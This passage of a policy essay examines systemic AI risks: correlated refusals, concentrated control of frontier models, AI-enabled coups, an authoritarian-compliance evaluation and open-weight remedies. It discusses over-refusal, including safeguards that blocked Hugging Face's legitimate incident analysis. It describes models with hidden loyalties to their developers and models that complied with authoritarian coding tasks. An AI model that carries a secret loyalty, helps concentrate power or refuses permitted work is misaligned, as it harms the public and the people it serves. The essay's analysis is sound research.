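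The substitutes may also come to depend on the same models. The Board notes that chatbots increasingly summarise the web for people searching it, and that social media companies use language models to moderate posts. If the same model wrote search summaries, moderated posts and answered chatbot questions, one restriction could affect all three sources. It isn't known how often this happens. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using its data rights under the Digital Services Act to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

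Sceptics can answer that competition works against uniform restrictions, because a provider can win customers by answering questions its rivals refuse. The facts are still on the open web, and people who see a refusal know to look there. A failing bank can bring down its creditors, but one model's refusal usually doesn't cause another's, unless the second model is trained on the first's restricted answers. Calling every widespread annoyance systemic would also make the word useless for identifying the worst dangers.

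Similar restrictions across models can also be desirable. If nine models refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen and a tenth explains it, the nine refusals protect hardly anyone. Overlap makes a restriction harder to get around, which is useful if the restriction is justified and harmful if it isn't. Assessing the risk therefore requires judging what the models restrict as well as measuring how much their restrictions overlap.

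The sceptics currently have the better case on open refusals outside China, because users can easily ask another model and often get an answer. Their case is much weaker for slanted answers, because competition and the open web help only people who suspect they need a second source, and a fluent answer gives users little reason to suspect that.

### Could the cure restrict speech too?

A legal duty to reduce systemic risk might lead providers to restrict lawful speech. The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks also includes harm to elections, "civic discourse" and public security. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls these topics broad and ambiguous, and notes a strong consensus that disinformation is a key risk. But much disinformation is legal, and officials and users may disagree about what counts as disinformation.

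OpenAI can most easily reduce the risk of a false answer about an election by having ChatGPT decline the subject, as Google did with Gemini. A regulator that finds false voting information can cite a specific failure and threaten a large fine, but there is much less evidence when people never receive a correct answer. Chinese companies face a similar imbalance on a far larger scale.

The European Commission usually replies to such criticism that nothing in the act requires a company to remove lawful content. The text supports this. Article 34 lists harm to free expression among the risks, so a provider that refuses too much is creating one of the risks it has to reduce. Article 35 requires providers to take proportionate measures and consider their effect on fundamental rights. Palumbo adds that the law leaves providers to decide which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision.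 Chinese rules, by contrast, list political content that a model may not produce.

This reply answers the charge that the law orders censorship, but not the worry about incentives. A company that has discretion but faces vague duties and a possible fine may still choose the cautious answer without any official asking. Whether that happens depends largely on what the auditors measure. If they look only for false or harmful answers, OpenAI can improve ChatGPT's results by making it refuse more. The auditors could test it with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate political requests, as Anthropic does in its own election tests, and count needless refusals as failures too.

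## Does concentrated control of frontier models endanger society?

People who depend on a few frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also depend on whoever can change or withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, can change the rule behind ChatGPT's refusals at any time, even after an auditor has counted how often it refuses lawful requests. Concentrated control is a risk even while the models answer freely, because the people in control could restrict them later or use them to gain power over others.

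### How few companies and governments are involved

Nobody keeps an official list of frontier providers, but a July 2026 comparison gives a rough idea of their number. It ranked 20 models from nine developers, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Five of the developers are American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu), so two governments can give orders to all nine. Wang and Göksel blame this concentration on the cost of training a top model, which they put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

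Business use is even more concentrated. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for models that companies access through programming interfaces. That estimate is a year old, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

The providers in turn depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training AI, though Google also designs its own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had over 60% of the world cloud computing market in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. All three also offer Claude to their own customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that these customers got Fable 5 back soon after Anthropic's direct customers did.

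China controls some bottlenecks too. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, from Stanford political economist Andrew Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. The American government therefore doesn't control the whole supply chain, but a dispute over one part of it could affect providers everywhere.

### Why the number of companies matters to a government

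The Commerce Department made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide by writing one letter to one company, while a government that wants to silence a country's newspapers may have to deal with hundreds of editors.

The White House needed only a request to limit early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It was reportedly worried about cybersecurity again, and OpenAI wanted more clarity about future approvals, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Longer Ramblings' *Fables* adds that officials were to approve the first customers one by one, which the June executive order on early access to new models didn't require. If such approvals become routine, large companies might shape the process to suit themselves. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* raises the concern that only a small number of models would then be approved.

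But having many providers doesn't prevent state control. China has more than a thousand AI services, and they all answer to one regulator. Large companies may also be better able to resist government pressure than small ones. Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts, which a start-up with ten employees probably couldn't. An order is quick and easy to enforce when there are few providers, but whether a bad order can be stopped depends more on the law and the courts.

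### Could control of AI help someone seize power?

The most serious fear is that a few people could use AI to take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse, resign or warn the public. If AI could do their work, that person would no longer need their cooperation.

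Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Heads of state or company leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model, which would keep serving the developer after an army or ministry had adopted it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers, while everyone else had weaker tools. A frontier provider has both the control over training needed to make a model loyal and the control over access needed to keep it from others.

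The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses the term "extreme power concentration" for a future in which a tiny group makes most of the important decisions. That could happen gradually, without a coup. If AI did most of the work in an economy, for instance, the AI's owners might receive most of the income, and a government that taxed them would depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

Much less capable AI is enough to steer information. Grok, for example, was instructed to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. A provider allied with a usurper could use similar instructions to suppress reports of arrests or troop movements.

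Some people in the AI industry have worried about concentrated control for years. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk to warn against a structure in which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to. OpenAI now has a team that studies how to preserve individual rights as AI advances, including what Dean Ball calls concentration of power risks in *Introducing Intelligence Age*.

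Claude's constitution tells it to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. Hall objects in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document and can rewrite it at any time. He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no institutions to bind his successors to them.

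No one has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the case for this danger rests on reasoning and historical analogy. It also assumes that one group gets far ahead of its rivals, or that institutions hand over important work to AI without checking the results. If several companies and states had comparable models, each could help detect and resist a coup attempt by another. But a successful coup could be very hard to undo, and Hall argues that constraints must be in place before anyone has the power to ignore them.

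### Dependence on another country's decisions

The Fable 5 shutdown showed the danger to countries without frontier models of their own. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called for stronger European technological sovereignty (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology risks being suddenly cut off (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, admitted that "we have rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves" (Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*).

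Some of these reactions probably overstate the immediate harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, so they can hardly have come to depend on it. Retailleau also used the occasion to promote French technology companies.

A later shutdown could do more damage, because governments plan to rely on AI much more. Denmark expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If a Danish municipality had cut its staff and a foreign government then withdrew the model, the municipality would have too few people to process applications.

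European businesses have been less alarmed than politicians. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, most put performance and productivity ahead of full control over their AI. The European Union depends on outside suppliers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, so AI is only part of that dependence.

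Xi Jinping also criticised such restrictions in a July 2026 speech, calling on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This is good advice for the American government, but China itself blocks foreign chatbots for political reasons.

### The case for keeping dangerous models in few hands

Defenders of concentrated control start with the risk of misuse. If a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a hospital's computers, each additional company that holds its weights is another target for thieves and another site to inspect. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear weapons materials. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for abuse, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off.

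Many critics of concentration accept part of this argument. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agrees that nobody should help an unverified stranger make a pathogen, but objects to people making such choices for the public in secret. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski also takes the dangers seriously, but he thinks safety has become a reason to let a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier.

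The essay in the *Bulletin* also claims that America can beat China at developing frontier AI but not at centralising it, so a democracy that centralises AI has already conceded. This is a weak objection to safety controls, because a government can restrict one dangerous function without centralising the rest. The misuse argument supports such narrow controls and good security for model weights, but it doesn't show that three companies are safer than ten equally careful ones.

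### When a refusal limits power

A model's refusal can also hinder a ruler. Suppose a police chief asks a model to build a system that identifies protesters from photographs. If the model refuses, he needs a programmer to build it, and the programmer may refuse or tell a journalist. Whether models refuse such work matters more as officials give more of it to AI.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tests whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments and tried them on five models in March 2026. The scenarios include building surveillance systems, spreading disinformation and using customers' data to find a company's critics. Some requests are direct, while others use euphemisms, unfold over several messages or come in a document. In the hardest scenarios, the user requests a routine change to a program whose authoritarian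 purpose is obvious from the rest of the code. AI judges scored each reply out of 5, and Hall counted a score of at least 4 as resistance.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. All five models complied almost every time when the task was to edit code. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database for a social credit system, which scores citizens' behaviour. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

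Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human ratings, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between direct requests and code is too large for judging errors to explain easily. The failure on code is the more worrying result because bureaucracies divide work into small technical tasks.

According to Free Systems, Anthropic now uses the evaluation to train and test Claude, and reported better results for Opus 4.8. Training on a test can raise a model's score without making it more reliable in new situations, so Hall wants more scenarios that developers can't see in advance. A version with 103 held-out scenarios existed by July 2026. Live in the Future, which copied that version's leaderboard, reports that the best models resisted about 90% of the requests and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 12%. That account contradicts itself in places. For example, it gives Llama 4 Maverick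 an overall score of zero but also says the model refused every direct request.

Training models to refuse more requests isn't always better. Hall points out that a request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could come from a repressive state or an ordinary town council, and the model may be unable to tell which. Companies that train their models to refuse such work could also end up overruling elected governments. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

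### Who could remove these refusals

Hall concedes that the head of a frontier company or a powerful official can always get around a model's refusals. The company can retrain the model or keep an unrestricted version. A government can demand such a version as a condition of a contract, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can treat the refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier. Anyone with an open-weight model can modify their own copy to stop it refusing.

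Trained refusals are better at stopping a junior official or an outsider than a president or chief executive, who are the main concern in the literature on coups. To restrain leaders, a company would need rules that no one person can change and records of who used which model version and for what. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies also apply their rules against coups to internal use and let outsiders check models for secret loyalties.

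Refusals of this kind are also less effective when there are good substitutes, because the police chief needs only one provider whose model will build his system. Having several independent suppliers helps a citizen whose chatbot won't write a protest flyer, but also an official who wants to identify the protesters.

### Open-weight models as a remedy

Open-weight models offer the most direct protection against a shutdown like that of June 2026, because a provider can't recall copies from other people's machines. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) expects Moonshot's Kimi K3 to increase the "sovereign intelligence" of anyone who can run it, but he also expects unforeseen problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

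Live in the Future recounts a case from July 2026 that shows the practical value of models that users can run themselves. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face then did the analysis with Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

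How well an open-weight model can substitute for a closed one depends on how far behind it is. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on its general index of capabilities. That estimate predates Fable 5 and Kimi K3, so it may no longer hold. Hall wrote in Free Systems that K3 appeared nearly as powerful as Fable 5 on a range of coding tasks, but this was before Moonshot had released the weights, and K3 could be further behind on other tasks.

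Running a large model is also expensive. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is slightly more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. A server with enough memory costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A user can rent one by the hour, or pay another company for access to the model, but then depends on a cloud company that a government can also command. Smaller versions run on ordinary computers but are less capable.

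Liu and colleagues point out that leading Chinese open-weight models can carry political restrictions into other countries. These restrictions can affect even answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Kimi K2.5's answer to how Australia views the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

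On politically sensitive topics, Kimi recited official Chinese positions in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. On the ten most affected topics, the average share of such answers across all four models rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. An AI model scored the answers, and the companies hosting the models may have added instructions, so the weights may not explain all of this. CEIAS also cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which politically sensitive context, such as a mention of Tibet, made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

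Retraining can remove some restrictions, as it did with R1, but the modified Qwen model that Ko tested kept some official Chinese positions even after it stopped refusing.

The strongest objection to open weights is misuse, because anyone who can remove political restrictions can remove safety refusals too. According to Hall, Kimi K3 had none of Fable 5's guardrails. American officials had just made Anthropic and OpenAI delay or restrict their models, but this Chinese model, with similar coding ability, was available without those limits. Hall says he doesn't know whether open-weight models will make such precautions pointless or China will hold back its models once they become truly dangerous.

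A sensible rule would judge each release by what the model adds to the tools people already have. Releasing weights that add little does little harm and protects many users from censorship or sudden loss of access. If tests show that a model gives substantial new help with a pathogen, the developer should withhold the weights, because no one can recall them after release.

### Public models, several suppliers and outside oversight

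| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Withdrawal of a model, and restrictions that users can retrain away | Users can remove safety refusals too |
| Publicly funded models | A foreign government's decision to cut off access | The government that pays may want to control the answers |
| Several suppliers | One company's refusals or failure | Suppliers in one country are under the same government |
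| Outside oversight of companies | Misuse of a model by the company's own leaders | Overseers may lack power or become too close to the companies |

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe can't match models such as Fable 5. He would secure access to such models through contracts linked to investment in data centres, and back those contracts with threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity that new developers would need, and that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind.

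A public model can be useful without being the best. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data. It was well behind the leading commercial models, but outsiders can inspect it much more fully than R1. Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete at the frontier. Either kind of project would need protection from political interference in its models' answers, like the protection public broadcasters have in some countries.

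Using several suppliers is cheaper and quicker, but a Danish tax office with contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could lose all three if the American government ordered them to cut off service. The office would be better protected if it also had an open-weight model on Danish servers, tested in advance on its most important tasks. That model might do the work less well, but the office could keep paying refunds while it looked for a replacement.

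Oversight addresses what companies do with their own models. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, argues the rules governing AI are too important to leave to the companies. Hall suggests that Anthropic create an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay a launch by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after an employee petition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. Hall supports the idea but thinks the body would need independent experts, broad membership, consequences for companies that stay out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back its decisions.

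These proposals mainly restrain companies, not governments. An external board at Anthropic could have delayed the launch of Fable 5, but it couldn't have kept the model online after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would have needed a court, Congress or a change of mind at the Commerce Department to do that.
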